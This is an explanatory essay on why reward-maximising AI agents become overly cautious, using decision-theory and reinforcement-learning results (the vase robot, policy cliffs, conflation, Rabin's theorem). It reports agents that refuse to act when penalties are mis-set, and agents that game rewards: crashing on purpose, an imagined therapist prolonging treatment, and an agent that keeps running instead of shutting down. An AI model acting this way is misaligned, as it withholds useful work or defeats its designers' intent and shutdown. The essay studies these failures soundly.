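# Why utility-maximising AI agents can become too cautious

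## The claim and the ideas it rests on

A utility-maximising agent is a computer program, or a robot controlled by one, that chooses the option whose possible outcomes score highest on average. The designer decides how each outcome is scored. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error, works this way. It occasionally produces an agent that does almost nothing, such as a simulated vehicle that will not set off or a card player that sits out every hand.

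One explanation for why these agents become too cautious is that an agent with a fixed numerical goal can switch from acting to doing nothing when a single number in that goal changes slightly. No single text seems to state this claim in full, but parts of it appear in decision theory, AI safety research and engineers' remarks about tuning their agents. Judging the claim requires a few definitions and one worked example.

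### Utilities, rewards and policies

A *utility function* is a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent is to prefer. Since an agent rarely knows which outcome will follow, it also needs a way to compare gambles. The usual way is *expected utility*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines for an act A as

EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o)

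To calculate the expected utility of an act A, we multiply the utility of each possible outcome o by the probability that A leads to it, then add up the results. An *expected utility maximiser* picks the act with the highest total.

The encyclopedia's example is a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Suppose the utilities are 10 for staying dry with free hands, 5 for staying dry while carrying an umbrella, and 0 for getting wet. Taking the umbrella is then worth 5 and leaving it 4, so the walker takes it. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, the order of the outcomes is the same, but taking the umbrella is worth 4 and leaving it 4.4, so the walker makes the bolder choice and leaves it. The choice therefore depends on the gaps between the utilities as well as their order. The overall scale doesn't matter, since multiplying every utility by ten or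 adding seven to each never changes the choice.

In reinforcement learning, the utility function is a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each step the agent takes. The agent adds up or averages these numbers over time. It learns a *policy*, a rule for what to do in each situation. The agent can often take the *null action*, which means doing nothing and usually has zero utility and no penalty.

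### The robot and the vase

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the designer rewards only moving the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The obvious fix is to penalise breaking the vase, and the designer then has to decide how large the penalty should be.

Suppose that delivering the box is worth 1, that doing nothing is worth 0, and that the only route carries a 1% chance of breaking the vase, at a cost C. The robot delivers the box either way. Then

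value of acting = 1 − 0.01 × C

| Cost of a broken vase (C) | Value of acting | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.50 | delivers the box |
| 99 | 0.01 | delivers the box |
| 100 | 0 | either, at random or by habit |
| 101 | −0.01 | nothing |
| 200 | −1.00 | nothing |

The *indifference point* is the value of C at which the agent ranks acting and the null action equally. Setting 1 − 0.01 × C equal to zero gives C = 100. More generally, if the task is worth b and the accident has probability p, the indifference point is b/p.

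Raising C from 99 to 101, or about 2%, turns a robot that always acts into one that never does. No value in between makes it deliver half the boxes, because the rule depends only on which of two numbers is larger. Over a thousand deliveries at C = 99, the robot breaks about ten vases and still has a net gain of 10 (1,000 minus 990). At C = 101, the same deliveries would produce a net loss of 10, so it makes none.

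Lowering C from 101 to 99 puts the robot back to work. Small changes in the other quantities matter too. With C at 99, the robot stops if the value of the task falls from 1 to 0.98, or if its estimate of the risk rises from 1% to 1.02%. Far from the indifference point, even large changes can have no effect. If C rises from 10 to 90, the robot still delivers every box.

So the robot's behaviour jumps, but the value at stake near the jump is tiny. A robot that uses 101 instead of the correct 99 forgoes 0.01 per delivery, an instance of a general bound on how much value a wrong policy can lose. A designer who thinks a vase is worth 20 but writes 101 to be safe forgoes 0.80 per delivery. That loss is serious, but it comes from a fivefold exaggeration, not from a small *perturbation*, meaning a small change in one or more of the numbers.

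The same threshold appears in practice even when no probabilities are involved. *Imagined Potential Games* (2024), a paper on simulated agents that have to move past one another, notes that an agent gets stuck if its reward for approaching the goal is positive but smaller than the penalty for the energy it spends. For driving, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) calculates the indifference points of several published reward functions in kilometres per collision.

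### Why doing nothing has an advantage

Raising C lowers the value of acting but leaves the null action at zero, since a robot that stands still breaks nothing. Further penalties, such as for scratched furniture or noise, also lower the value of every option that risks incurring them, which in the vase example is every option except the null action. With enough penalties, the null action becomes the best option even though its value is still zero. An *impact penalty*, a term subtracted from the goal for changes the agent makes to the world, is especially likely to favour the null action, because most versions measure change against a world in which the agent does nothing, as *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) points out.

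In the extreme case, there is a penalty but no reward. Acting is then worth −0.01 × C, which is negative for any positive C. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, call this the "inaction trap". They train language models to carry out tasks step by step, and in a controlled sweep, training on the penalty alone reduced task success to zero in every run. They consider this collapse a "wiring error" that a designer can avoid by keeping a reward for the finished task as the main driver.

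The vase example overstates the advantage of the null action because the robot's only alternative is one risky route. If the robot could also take a slower route, worth 0.8 and with a 0.1% chance of breaking the vase, it would take the direct route while C was below about 22, and the slower one from there until C reached 800. Moving C from 99 to 101 would no longer change its behaviour. If the slower route were perfectly safe, the robot would never choose the null action, however large C was. As the penalty rises, an agent moves to safer options, but it chooses the null action only when no other option has a positive expected value.

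Designers also choose the value of the null action. *Taming an autonomous surface vehicle for path following and collision avoidance* (2019) describes a simulated vessel that would have scored zero by waiting in a safe spot. To discourage this, the designers give it a small constant "living penalty" at every step. They set the penalty so that the vessel scores zero when it follows the path at a tenth of full speed with no obstacles nearby. In the vase example, a penalty of 0.05 for standing still would move the indifference point from 100 to 105, but would not remove it.

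Doing nothing can also cause harm. Amodei and colleagues observe that stopping suddenly is not passive for a robot carrying a heavy box. A reward function that always scores the null action at zero is therefore wrong in such cases, even before any penalty is added.

### Timid behaviour, justified caution and conservatism

A robot that stands still at C = 101 is behaving correctly if a broken vase really is that bad. If the value the designer actually intends is 20, the robot is failing at its job. *Timid behaviour* means choosing the null action, or stalling, when acting would be better by the designer's intended values, so the term covers only the second case. Watching the robot isn't enough to tell which case it is, because it behaves the same way in both.

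Practitioners seem to use the word "timid" more than researchers do. 1cademy's *Timid Behavior in Reinforcement Learning*, a contributor-written study note, applies it to an agent that stagnates because penalties are too many or too large relative to the main rewards. Another 1cademy entry, *Abnormal Behavior Types Due to Improper Reward Setting*, lists timid behaviour alongside reckless and greedy behaviour. These notes are little basis for a technical term, but the pattern is familiar. Unity's *best practices* for training agents warn that overly large negative rewards can teach an agent unwanted avoidance.

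The closest scholarly equivalent is probably "agent cowardice", from *Multi-Agent Modeling Using Intelligent Agents in the Game of Lerpa* (2007). Lerpa is a card game in which a player can lose three chips on one bad hand. The learning agent lost chips at the start and soon stopped playing. After forty hands it tried a few more, lost again, and sat out for good. It had judged the game by its results as a beginner, then stopped before it could gain the experience that would have changed its estimate. Forcing it to play its first 200 hands, before letting it make its own choices, fixed the problem.

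*Justified caution* is hesitation that fits the actual risk. In *Learning to Be Cautious* (2021), a simulated car trains on a road with obstacles only in the ditch, then encounters obstacles on the road. Policies that consider several possible rewards for the new situation slow down and hit fewer obstacles, while the others almost always drive at full speed. Slowing down takes more time, but the risk of hitting an obstacle justifies it.

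*The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes "exploration paralysis", in which a robot keeps replanning inside the area it has mapped and never enters the unmapped area where its goal lies. The paper also offers a test for telling adaptive hesitation from excessive caution. Hesitation is adaptive if the unknown area holds credible threats or the robot lacks the information to go on safely. But if the robot keeps circling without gaining new information, despite a known reward ahead, its configuration gives too much weight to familiar areas. This can happen when the penalty on uncertainty is too high or the planning horizon is too short.

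*Conservatism* is a deliberate design choice to give up some expected performance to avoid bad outcomes. The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) has a setting for how pessimistic it is. At 95%, it considers the most probable models of the world whose probabilities add up to 95%, and plans for the worst case among them. It also hands some decisions to a mentor. The term is not always used for a deliberate choice. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025), "overly conservative" describes an unwanted result, in which agents that received heavy penalties early in training remained too cautious afterwards.

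*Robustness*, a separate idea, means that results stay acceptable when the goal or the model of the world is somewhat wrong. A robot that never moves is robust to any error in C if we count only broken vases, but it fails at every setting if we also count delivered boxes.

### Sensitivity, direction and rigidity

The claim combines three statements that could each be true or false independently: behaviour is too sensitive to the numbers, the switch is towards inaction, and a rigid specification is the cause.

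The vase example proves that a small perturbation *can* flip an agent's behaviour. Finding out whether this happens often requires changing one number in small steps, holding everything else constant, and recording what the agent does at each step. Engineers' anecdotes seldom meet that standard. In *Lattice Annotated Temporal (LAT) Logic for Non-Markovian Reasoning* (2025), an agent in a shooting game learned to hide behind mountains when the penalty for getting shot was 400, and played a more balanced game when it was 200. The penalty clearly mattered, but halving it is a large change, and the behaviour could have shifted gradually anywhere between the two values.

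The claim about direction needs evidence that errors in the numbers lead to inaction more often than to recklessness. Showing that excessive penalties cause failures is not enough, because we also need to know what happens when penalties are too low. *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds* (2022) tested both, and found that simulated walkers reached their destinations reliably at a collision penalty of about −0.05 and did worse with larger or smaller penalties. *Imagined Potential Games* reports that when the collision penalty was too small, agents crashed on purpose, because a crash ended the run and stopped negative rewards from accumulating.

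Adding a penalty can even make an agent more active. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, Li and Shi compared agents trained on success alone with agents also penalised for destructive commands. The penalised agents committed 0.66 violations per episode, compared with 3.71 for the others, and issued about 13 productive commands, compared with about 4. Both groups solved roughly a tenth of the tasks, so we can conclude little about competence. If there is a general tendency towards inaction, it has to come from the fixed value of the null action, or from designers who make penalties too large more often than too small.

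Rigidity is the hardest part to test. A utility function is a *rigid specification* if the designer fixes its numbers in advance, the agent has no uncertainty about it, and nobody can correct it while the agent runs. In other designs, such as the one in *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), the agent treats the written reward function as evidence of what the designer wants and works out the rest from the context in which the designer wrote it.

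Uncertainty by itself does not remove the threshold. Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to C being 20 or 182. The average is 101, so acting is worth −0.01 and the robot stands still, as it would if it were certain that C was 101. If it can ask for the value of C without losing any utility, it acts when the answer is 20, gaining 0.80, and does nothing when the answer is 182, so asking is worth 0.40 on average. An agent that is already certain gains nothing by asking. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) derives the same point formally, showing that when acting is the better choice and the agent has no uncertainty, deferring to a rational overseer has the same expected payoff as acting at once.

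Loosening the specification can also make an agent more cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use their method to plan risk-averse behaviour in unfamiliar settings. Amodei and colleagues suggest making an agent uncertain about its reward, with a prior belief that random changes to the world are more likely bad than good, so that it avoids large effects. A test of whether rigidity causes timid behaviour would therefore have to compare agents that share the same average numbers and differ only in whether they can learn more about the goal or accept correction. It would also have to rule out causes in the learning process, since the Lerpa player's timidity was cured without making its scoring rule any less rigid.

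## Proofs about how the best policy changes with the numbers

The robot in the vase example makes one choice between two options. Most agents make many choices in sequence, and each action affects the situations they face later, so a small error in one number could in principle grow along the way. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, analyses this more general case. Xu focuses on language models trained by reinforcement learning, but the core proofs cover almost any agent that maximises a discounted sum of rewards.

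### Smooth values, sudden switches

The setting is a *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning. It has a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each action in each state. It also has a *discount factor*, γ (0 ≤ γ < 1), which makes later rewards count for less. A reward of 1 counts as 1 now, γ one step later and γ² two steps later, so an agent that receives 1 at every step for ever has a discounted total of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). This is 10 if γ is 0.9 and 100 if γ is 0.99, so 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps the agent looks ahead.

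Let Q(s, a) be the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. The best action in a state is the one with the highest Q. These values satisfy the *Bellman equation*:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (expected value of the highest Q in the next state)

Now suppose someone edits the reward function, and no reward moves by more than ε. Let D be the largest change this causes in any Q. The first term on the right changes by at most ε. The second changes by at most γ × D, because the highest Q in the next state can't move further than the largest change in any Q. So D ≤ ε + γD, and therefore

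D ≤ ε / (1 − γ)

Mathematicians call this *Lipschitz continuity* with constant 1/(1 − γ), which means the output changes by at most that constant times the change in the input. With γ at 0.99, changing every reward by up to 0.001 changes each Q by at most 0.1.

The agent's behaviour may change less smoothly, because it depends only on which Q is highest. Xu proves that if every state has a single best action, and this stays true for all reward functions close to the current one, the best policy changes continuously with the reward. If the agent has a finite list of actions, a small enough edit to the reward doesn't change the policy at all, because the agent can't move gradually from delivering a box to not delivering it. But if two actions tie for best in some state, a small edit can make the policy jump from one to the other.

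To prove that the jump exists, we raise the Q-value of one tied action by a tiny amount δ, then use the Bellman equation to work backwards to the reward function that would produce the new Q-values. That reward function differs from the original by at most (1 + γ) × δ. Since δ can be as small as we like, an arbitrarily small change to the reward function can make the chosen action the only best one. Settling ties at random doesn't remove the jump. A robot that tosses a coin at C = 100 delivers half its boxes, but at C = 99.99 it delivers all of them.

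The jump happens at an exact tie, so an agent close to a tie changes its behaviour only if the edit is large enough to cross it. Xu's bound limits the change in each Q to at most ε/(1 − γ), so the lead of one action over another shrinks by at most twice that. With γ at 0.99 and an edit of up to 0.001, an action that leads by more than 0.2 is certain to stay the best. The lead needed for this guarantee grows as γ approaches 1.

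The proofs don't show how often agents are near a tie. Xu argues that ties are common in language, where many phrasings of a correct answer earn the same reward. Whether acting and the null action are often close in value is a separate empirical question. The proofs also don't favour inaction. The construction works for whichever tied action we choose to raise, so it can make an idle robot start working or a working robot stop.

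Xu uses ties to explain several failures of language models. One is the "clever slacker", a model that answers correctly but ignores instructions about format or length. If the reward depends only on correctness, all correct answers tie, whether or not they follow the instructions. A small penalty for length breaks the tie, and the best policy jumps to the shortest correct answers, which in this case is what the designer wants.

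Developers often train one model on several rewards, such as those for mathematics, coding and safety. Xu treats such a model as if it maximised a weighted average of the rewards, so the same results follow, and a small change to one reward can break a tie in the average. This assumes that the weights stay fixed when the rewards change, which Xu acknowledges is a simplification.

All of these results are about the best policy, which training may not reach. Xu also ran perturbation experiments, but the proofs don't show how a half-trained agent will respond to a change in its reward. The Lerpa player stopped playing because of what it had learned from a few bad hands, which no one could have predicted from a theorem about optimal policies.

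### How much a wrong reward can cost

In the vase example, a complete change in behaviour caused a loss of only 0.01 per delivery. The loss is similarly limited for agents in general. Suppose the designer intends the reward function R, but the agent maximises R′, which differs from R by at most ε for every state and action. We can calculate the largest loss this mistake can cause.

For any fixed policy, the reward at each step under R differs from the reward under R′ by at most ε, so the policy's two totals differ by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ). Let A be the best policy for R, and B the best policy for R′.

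1. A's total under R′ is at most ε/(1 − γ) lower than its total under R.
2. B's total under R′ is at least as high as A's, because B is the best policy for R′.
3. B's total under R is at most ε/(1 − γ) lower than its total under R′.

Putting these together, B falls short of A, by the reward the designer intended, by at most

2ε / (1 − γ)

Since a steady income of x per step adds up to x/(1 − γ), this is equivalent to losing 2ε per step.

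In the vase example, each delivery is a separate decision, so γ is 0. Suppose the designer intends C = 99 but writes 101. The expected reward for delivering a box should be 0.01 but is −0.01, so ε is 0.02 and the bound is 0.04. That bound allows for errors in the rewards of both options. Here the null action's reward is correctly zero, so the limit halves to 0.02. The actual loss is 0.01, which is within that limit.

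The loss is small because a small error can only reverse a choice between options of nearly equal value.

The loss becomes large in a few circumstances, most obviously when the error is large, as when the designer in the previous section thinks a vase is worth 20 but writes 101. It's easy to underestimate ε, because it is the largest error anywhere in the reward function. If the numbers are accurate in ordinary situations but badly wrong in one the designer never considered, ε is large and the bound guarantees very little.

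Small losses can also add up. Suppose the robot has to decide once, at the start, whether to switch itself off for good, and γ is 0.999. Working is actually worth 0.01 per step, or 10 in total. If the wrong number makes it look like −0.01 per step, the robot switches itself off and loses the full 10. The loss per step is as small as before, but nobody can reverse the decision later.

A loss can be a small percentage of a delivery's value and still be large. If a delivery is worth 10,000 and carries a 1% risk of an accident that costs 990,000, delivering is worth 100 on average. Exaggerating the cost of the accident by 2% makes the robot stop delivering, which loses that 100. This is only 1% of the value of a delivery, but it may be far more than the robot could earn in any other way.

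### A small reward for the means

In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) construct an example in which a seemingly slight error leads to the worst possible result. They distinguish terminal goals, which people want for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which are means to something else. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or may dislike them and want to be healthy. An AI assistant that watches the choice can't tell which is true, and may reward the means as if it were the end.

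Their example has three states. At each step the agent can move or stay:

| State | Intended reward | If the agent moves | If the agent stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | reaches the means with probability q, otherwise remains | remains |
| Means | −1 | reaches the goal | remains |
| Goal | M, a large number | returns to the common state | returns to the common state |

The agent maximises its average reward per step, without discounting. Take M = 100 and q = 0.01. An agent that always moves spends on average 100 steps in the common state, one at the means and one at the goal. It earns 99 every 102 steps, or 0.97 per step, which is the highest possible average. Waiting in the common state for ever earns 0, and staying at the means for ever earns −1 per step, the lowest possible average.

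Suppose the reward function gives the means a reward of M/20, which is 5, instead of −1. Staying there scores 5 per step, while the full cycle scores 105 every 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step. The agent therefore goes to the means and never leaves. It gives up the 100 at the goal because collecting it would send the agent back to the common state for another long wait.

With a reward of M/20, this happens only if q is below 1/19. One of the paper's diagrams, which shows how much time the agent can spend in each state, uses q = 1/15, so the agent would still go on to the goal. In our example, where q is 0.01, any reward above 0.99 at the means keeps the agent there.

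Marklund and colleagues call the underlying error *conflation*, and define it using the value of each state. Roughly, the value V of a state is how much more than the long-run average the agent will earn in total if it starts there and acts optimally. A reward function r̂ conflates the intended reward r with V if there are numbers c > 0, k, and β greater than 0 and at most 1, such that

c × r̂ + k = (1 − β) × r + β × V

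The constants c and k only change the scale and starting point of r̂, which makes no difference to the best policy. β is the degree of conflation. At 100%, the agent receives the value of each state as if it were an immediate reward. In the example, with c = 1, k = 0 and V measured relative to the common state, a conflation of 5% gives:

| State | Intended reward | Value | Reward with 5% conflation |
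|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Means | −1 | 97.06 | 3.90 |
| Goal | 100 | 99.03 | 99.95 |

The means has a reward of −1, but it is one step from the goal, so its value is almost as high as the goal's. After mixing in 5% of that value, staying at the means scores 3.90 per step, while the full cycle scores 1.02.

Their Theorem 1 generalises this. For any minimum degree of conflation β, however small, every policy that is best for r̂ has an intended average reward of −1 if M is large enough and q is small enough. The proof assumes that q is below β/3 and M is above 9/β². For 5% conflation, that means q below about 0.017 and M above 3,600. These conditions are stricter than necessary, since the agent in the table stalls with M at 100.

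Marklund and colleagues fix the degree of conflation first, then choose M and q to make it harmful, so the theorem does not imply that the slightest conflation is harmful in every environment. With M = 100 and q = 0.01, the agent still continues to the goal when the conflation is 2.0%, but stalls when it is 2.1%.

The example is also consistent with the bound of 2ε per step. To make the agent stall, the designer has to raise the reward at the means from −1 to just above 0.99, an error of about 1.99. The bound is then 3.98 per step, and the agent loses 1.97. The error is about twice what a perfect agent earns per step, although it is small compared with a reward of 100.

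This agent stalls because the reward for an intermediate step is too high, not because it is cautious. The null action in this example is to wait in the common state, which carries no penalty, but the agent instead takes a penalty of 1 per step to stay somewhere worse. An engineer who blamed the stalling on overly large penalties and reduced the penalty for being at the means would make the problem worse.

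The same mechanism can produce a busy agent. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that earns reward each time a patient resists a compulsion for a minute. Curing the patient would end the rewards, so the therapist keeps assigning one-minute exercises and never moves on to longer ones. They also imagine an agent that is supposed to shut down but keeps running to collect rewards for steps towards shutdown. A simpler case occurred in an Atari game, where an agent with a learned reward function stayed at the top of a ladder.

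Conflation can arise when designers reward progress to speed up learning, although there has been a way to do this since 1999 without changing which policies rank highest. It can also arise when an agent learns its reward from people's choices. The standard method assumes that a person comparing two short clips of behaviour adds up the rewards within each clip. If people also consider what is likely to happen afterwards, and each clip shows a single step from the same starting state, Marklund and colleagues prove that the learned reward equals the value of each state plus a constant. This is 100% conflation, which at q = 0.01 makes the agent stall whenever M is above about 1.01.

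How often this happens outside the example is less clear. Marklund and colleagues expect trouble where states with high rewards are hard to revisit and states with low rewards but high value are easy to revisit. But Theorem 1 covers only the three-state case, and they think their definition of conflation is probably too strict to hold exactly in real settings.

### Smoothing the jump with randomness

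The jumps in Xu's proofs occur because the agent always takes the action with the highest score. *Entropy regularisation* prevents these jumps by adding a bonus for randomness to the reward. Entropy measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices, from zero if it always takes the same action to a maximum if it takes all actions equally often. The size of the bonus depends on a number α, called the temperature. The best policy then takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q includes future bonuses.

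In the vase example, the probability of delivering a box becomes 1/(1 + exp(−v/α)), where v = 1 − 0.01 × C is the value of acting:

| Cost of a broken vase (C) | No bonus | α = 0.01 | α = 0.1 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 99.3% | 62% |
| 99 | 100% | 73% | 52.5% | 50% |
| 101 | 0% | 27% | 47.5% | 50% |
| 200 | 0% | 0% | 0.005% | 27% |

With α at 0.1, moving C from 99 to 101 lowers the share of boxes delivered by 5 percentage points instead of 100. Xu proves a general version of this. If no reward changes by more than ε, the probability that the agent assigns to any action, or group of actions, changes by at most

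ε / (2α(1 − γ))

In the vase example, with ε = 0.02, α = 0.1 and γ = 0, the limit is 10 percentage points. Raising γ to 0.99 raises the limit to 1,000 percentage points, which is too large to rule anything out. So an agent that looks far ahead needs a larger bonus, or smaller errors, to get the same protection.

The drawback is that the agent sometimes takes an action it has calculated to be worse. With α at 1, the robot skips 38% of its deliveries when the penalty for a vase is 50. When the penalty is 200, it makes 27% of them, losing 1 on average each time. The bonus can't exceed α × ln(n) for an agent with n actions, so the average loss per step can't exceed that amount either. With two actions, this is about 0.69 × α. Xu warns that in a language model the extra randomness can blur the output and leave some probability on flawed or invented answers that score almost as well as good ones.

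Entropy regularisation also does not correct a wrong number. If the designer thinks a vase is worth 20 but writes 200, the robot with α = 0.1 delivers about one box in 22,000.

Developers of language models more often use a related method, which penalises the model for moving away from its starting version. Xu points out that this also settles ties, in favour of whatever the starting model was more likely to do. Whether the trained model becomes more or less cautious therefore depends on the starting model.

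### Is value fragile?

AI safety researchers have long disagreed about whether human value is "fragile". Those who believe it is argue that if a powerful agent optimised the future for a slightly wrong version of human values, the result would contain almost nothing of worth. The usual examples are an agent whose goal omits boredom, which might repeat a single excellent experience for ever, and an agent whose goal omits consciousness, which might fill the future with apparent flourishing that nobody experiences.

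These examples don't contradict the 2ε bound, because the bound requires the wrong goal to score every outcome close to how the right one does. The two goals may give an ordinary good life about the same score, but the wrong goal gives an endlessly repeated experience a top score and the right one gives it almost nothing, so ε is enormous. Nobody notices the error in familiar situations, but strong optimisation leads to unfamiliar ones, where the error can be this large.

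Sceptics reply that leaving out a whole ingredient is an odd example of a small mistake. A person describing a face might forget to mention nostrils, but a machine learning system trained on many faces rarely would. Its errors might be milder, and the resulting future might still be very good, though not the best possible. However, when researchers search for the image that most strongly activates part of an image-recognition network, they often get patterns that look like noise to people. A learned concept can match the human one on ordinary examples but differ from it at the extremes, which is where a maximiser searches.

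Much of this disagreement comes from the question of whether value is fragile being incomplete. Fragility measures sensitivity, so it depends on which perturbations are considered and on the dynamics, meaning everything that turns a goal into an outcome. Changing a number in an expected utility maximiser's utility function is a different perturbation from changing a learning agent's training data. The dynamics matter because the same flawed utility function could be disastrous in a strict maximiser and tolerable in a quantiliser, an agent that picks at random from its better options. People tend to conclude that value is fragile if they imagine a single all-powerful maximiser, and that it isn't if they imagine many systems that people gradually correct, so they may not disagree about value itself.

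Another proposal is to ignore the dynamics and ask which measure of distance makes value fragile. The vase example shows how much the measure matters. If we measure the error in the penalty for a broken vase, moving C from 99 to 101 is an error of 2, and the bound allows a loss of 4 per delivery, more than the delivery is worth. If we measure it in expected reward, the error is 0.02 and the bound is 0.04. The measure also matters for goals that an AI system learns, because two goals that people consider almost identical may be far apart in the system's internal representation, and the reverse is also possible.

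Nearly all of this debate is about agents that do too much. In the standard scenarios, an agent with a slightly wrong goal transforms the world in the wrong direction, so even if value is very fragile, that would not show that errors lead to inaction. The debate is more relevant to rigidity, because the worst scenarios assume that the agent keeps its flawed goal permanently. If people can keep modifying the agent, the outcome depends less on the size of the original error than on whether they correct it faster than the agent gains influence.

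## Arguments from decision theory about risk and caution

The proofs so far treat each reward as a separate number that might be slightly wrong. When outcomes are quantities, such as dollars won or boxes delivered, the designer usually picks a formula that converts them into utilities. The shape of that formula determines which risks the agent takes, and some shapes that look reasonable make the agent extremely cautious.

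### How a curve makes an agent cautious

Suppose an agent can choose between $40 for sure and an even chance of $100 or nothing. If its utility equals the number of dollars, the gamble is worth 50, so the agent takes it and is called *risk-neutral*. If its utility is the square root of the number of dollars, the sure $40 is worth 6.3 and the gamble only 5, so it takes the $40. This agent is *risk-averse* and would prefer any sure amount above $25 to the gamble. The square root is *concave*, meaning that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. If each extra dollar adds more, as when utility is the square of the amount, the agent is *risk-seeking* and prefers the gamble even to a sure $70.

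All three agents maximise expected utility. The curve describes their attitude to dollars. After converting dollars into utilities, each agent ranks its options only by their average utility.

Another concave curve is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is the agent's wealth and α sets how strongly the curve bends. Utility gets closer and closer to 1 as wealth grows, but never reaches it. Economists call this *constant absolute risk aversion*, because an agent with this curve makes the same choice between two gambles however rich it is.

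### Rabin's theorem

A little caution about small bets can imply a great deal of caution about large ones. *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (Rabin, 2000) proves this with a calibration theorem. If an expected utility maximiser with a concave utility function would refuse a 50-50 bet to lose $100 or gain $110 at every level of wealth, it must also refuse a 50-50 bet to lose $1,000, however much it could gain.

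To see why, let r be the utility the agent would lose if it lost $100 now.

1. *Gains.* Since the agent refuses the bet, gaining $110 adds at most r. It would also refuse the bet if it were $110 richer, so a second $110 adds no more than the $100 just before it. That $100 is the upper part of the first $110, where dollars add least, so it accounts for at most 10/11 of r. A third $110 adds at most (10/11)² of r, and so on. All possible gains together add at most r × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 11r.
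2. *Losses.* Losing $100 costs r, and losing a second $100 costs at least r. If the agent were $200 poorer, it would still refuse the bet, so losing a third $100 costs at least as much as gaining $110 would add at that point. Dollars are worth at least as much there as in the first $100, so the cost is at least 1.1r. The fourth $100 also costs at least 1.1r, the fifth and sixth at least 1.21r each, and so on. Losing $1,000 costs at least 2r × (1 + 1.1 + 1.21 + 1.331 + 1.4641), or about 12.2r.

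The loss costs at least 12.2r and no gain can add more than 11r, so the agent refuses. The same steps work for other small bets:

| Gain the agent refuses against a $100 loss | Loss it then refuses to risk on an even bet, whatever the gain |
|---|---|
| $101 | $8,400 |
| $105 | $1,800 |
| $110 | $1,000 |
| $125 | $600 |

A designer who bends the curve to make an agent slightly careful with $100 could therefore get an agent that turns down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $1 billion. But the theorem does not show that a small change in the curve causes a sudden change in behaviour. With the curve 1 − e^(−αw), for example, caution changes gradually. The agent refuses every even bet that could lose more than about 0.693/α dollars. If α is 0.001, the limit is $693, and raising α by 1% lowers it to $686.

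One objection is that the agent might not refuse the small bet at every level of wealth, as the theorem assumes, but accept it once richer. If the agent refuses only until it is $10,000 richer than today, it would risk $1,000 for a large enough gain. By the theorem's reasoning, that gain must still be at least about $700,000, so relaxing the assumption helps less than one might expect.

A more serious objection is that the agent might assign utility to changes in wealth instead of total wealth. Another paper called *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (Schechter, 2006) summarises a reply by the economists Cox and Sadiraj, who argue that Rabin's problem affects expected utility of wealth but not expected utility of income. Suppose an agent counts each dollar gained as 1 and each dollar lost as −1.2, whatever its starting wealth. It refuses to risk $100 for $110, because 110 is less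 than 120, but accepts a risk of $1,000 for $1,300. The derivation fails because refusing the bet at different levels of wealth no longer gives information about different parts of one curve. Economists disagree about whether this still counts as expected utility theory, since the same final wealth gets different scores depending on where the agent started. Whether it does matters little for reinforcement learning, where many reward functions score the change at each step and so may avoid the problem.

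Giving up expected utility does not automatically avoid this problem. *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2008) shows that similar arguments apply to general theories of choice that do not use the expected utility formula.

### Timidity and recklessness

Rabin's agent refuses large gains because its utility has a ceiling, but removing the ceiling causes problems too. Beckstead and Thomas (2020) argue in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* that every theory for ranking gambles must have at least one of three unattractive properties. They measure payoffs, such as lives saved or years of happy life, from a fixed baseline.

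- *Recklessness:* for any sure payoff, however good, and any probability, however tiny, some finite payoff is so large that the tiny chance of it is better.
- *Timidity:* for any percentage, however small, there is some chance of a payoff so good that no larger finite payoff could make up for reducing its probability by that percentage.
- *Non-transitivity:* some A is better than B, and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

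In one example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap looks like a good deal because it multiplies the payoff by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than a one in 10²¹ chance of working, and almost certainly dies at once.

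Someone who accepts every deal and has transitive preferences must prefer the final ticket to the first, which is reckless. Refusing any of the deals means turning down a vastly larger payoff to avoid a tiny extra risk, which is timid. The argument doesn't depend on the figures of ten and 0.1%. Avoiding timidity only requires that, for some small percentage, a large enough payoff always compensates for reducing the probability by that much. Repeating such deals makes the probability as small as we like.

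An expected utility maximiser is reckless if its utility function has no upper limit and timid if it has one. For example, an agent with the utility function 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is years of happy life, accepts the devil's first three offers and refuses the fourth. After the third, it has a ticket for 1,000 years, with a utility of 0.99995. Its utility cannot exceed 1, so no number of extra years could make up for a 0.1% drop in probability.

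Beckstead and Thomas identify several problems with timidity. Suppose one option has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. An alternative succeeds in exactly the same cases, but then has a 99% chance of saving 10,000 lives and a 1% chance of saving 999. The alternative seems clearly better. Each further improvement multiplies the larger number by ten and subtracts one from the smaller. After 1,000 improvements in total, the option has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 lives and otherwise saves nobody. A theory can timidly prefer the original option to this one only if it rejects at least one of these apparently obvious improvements.

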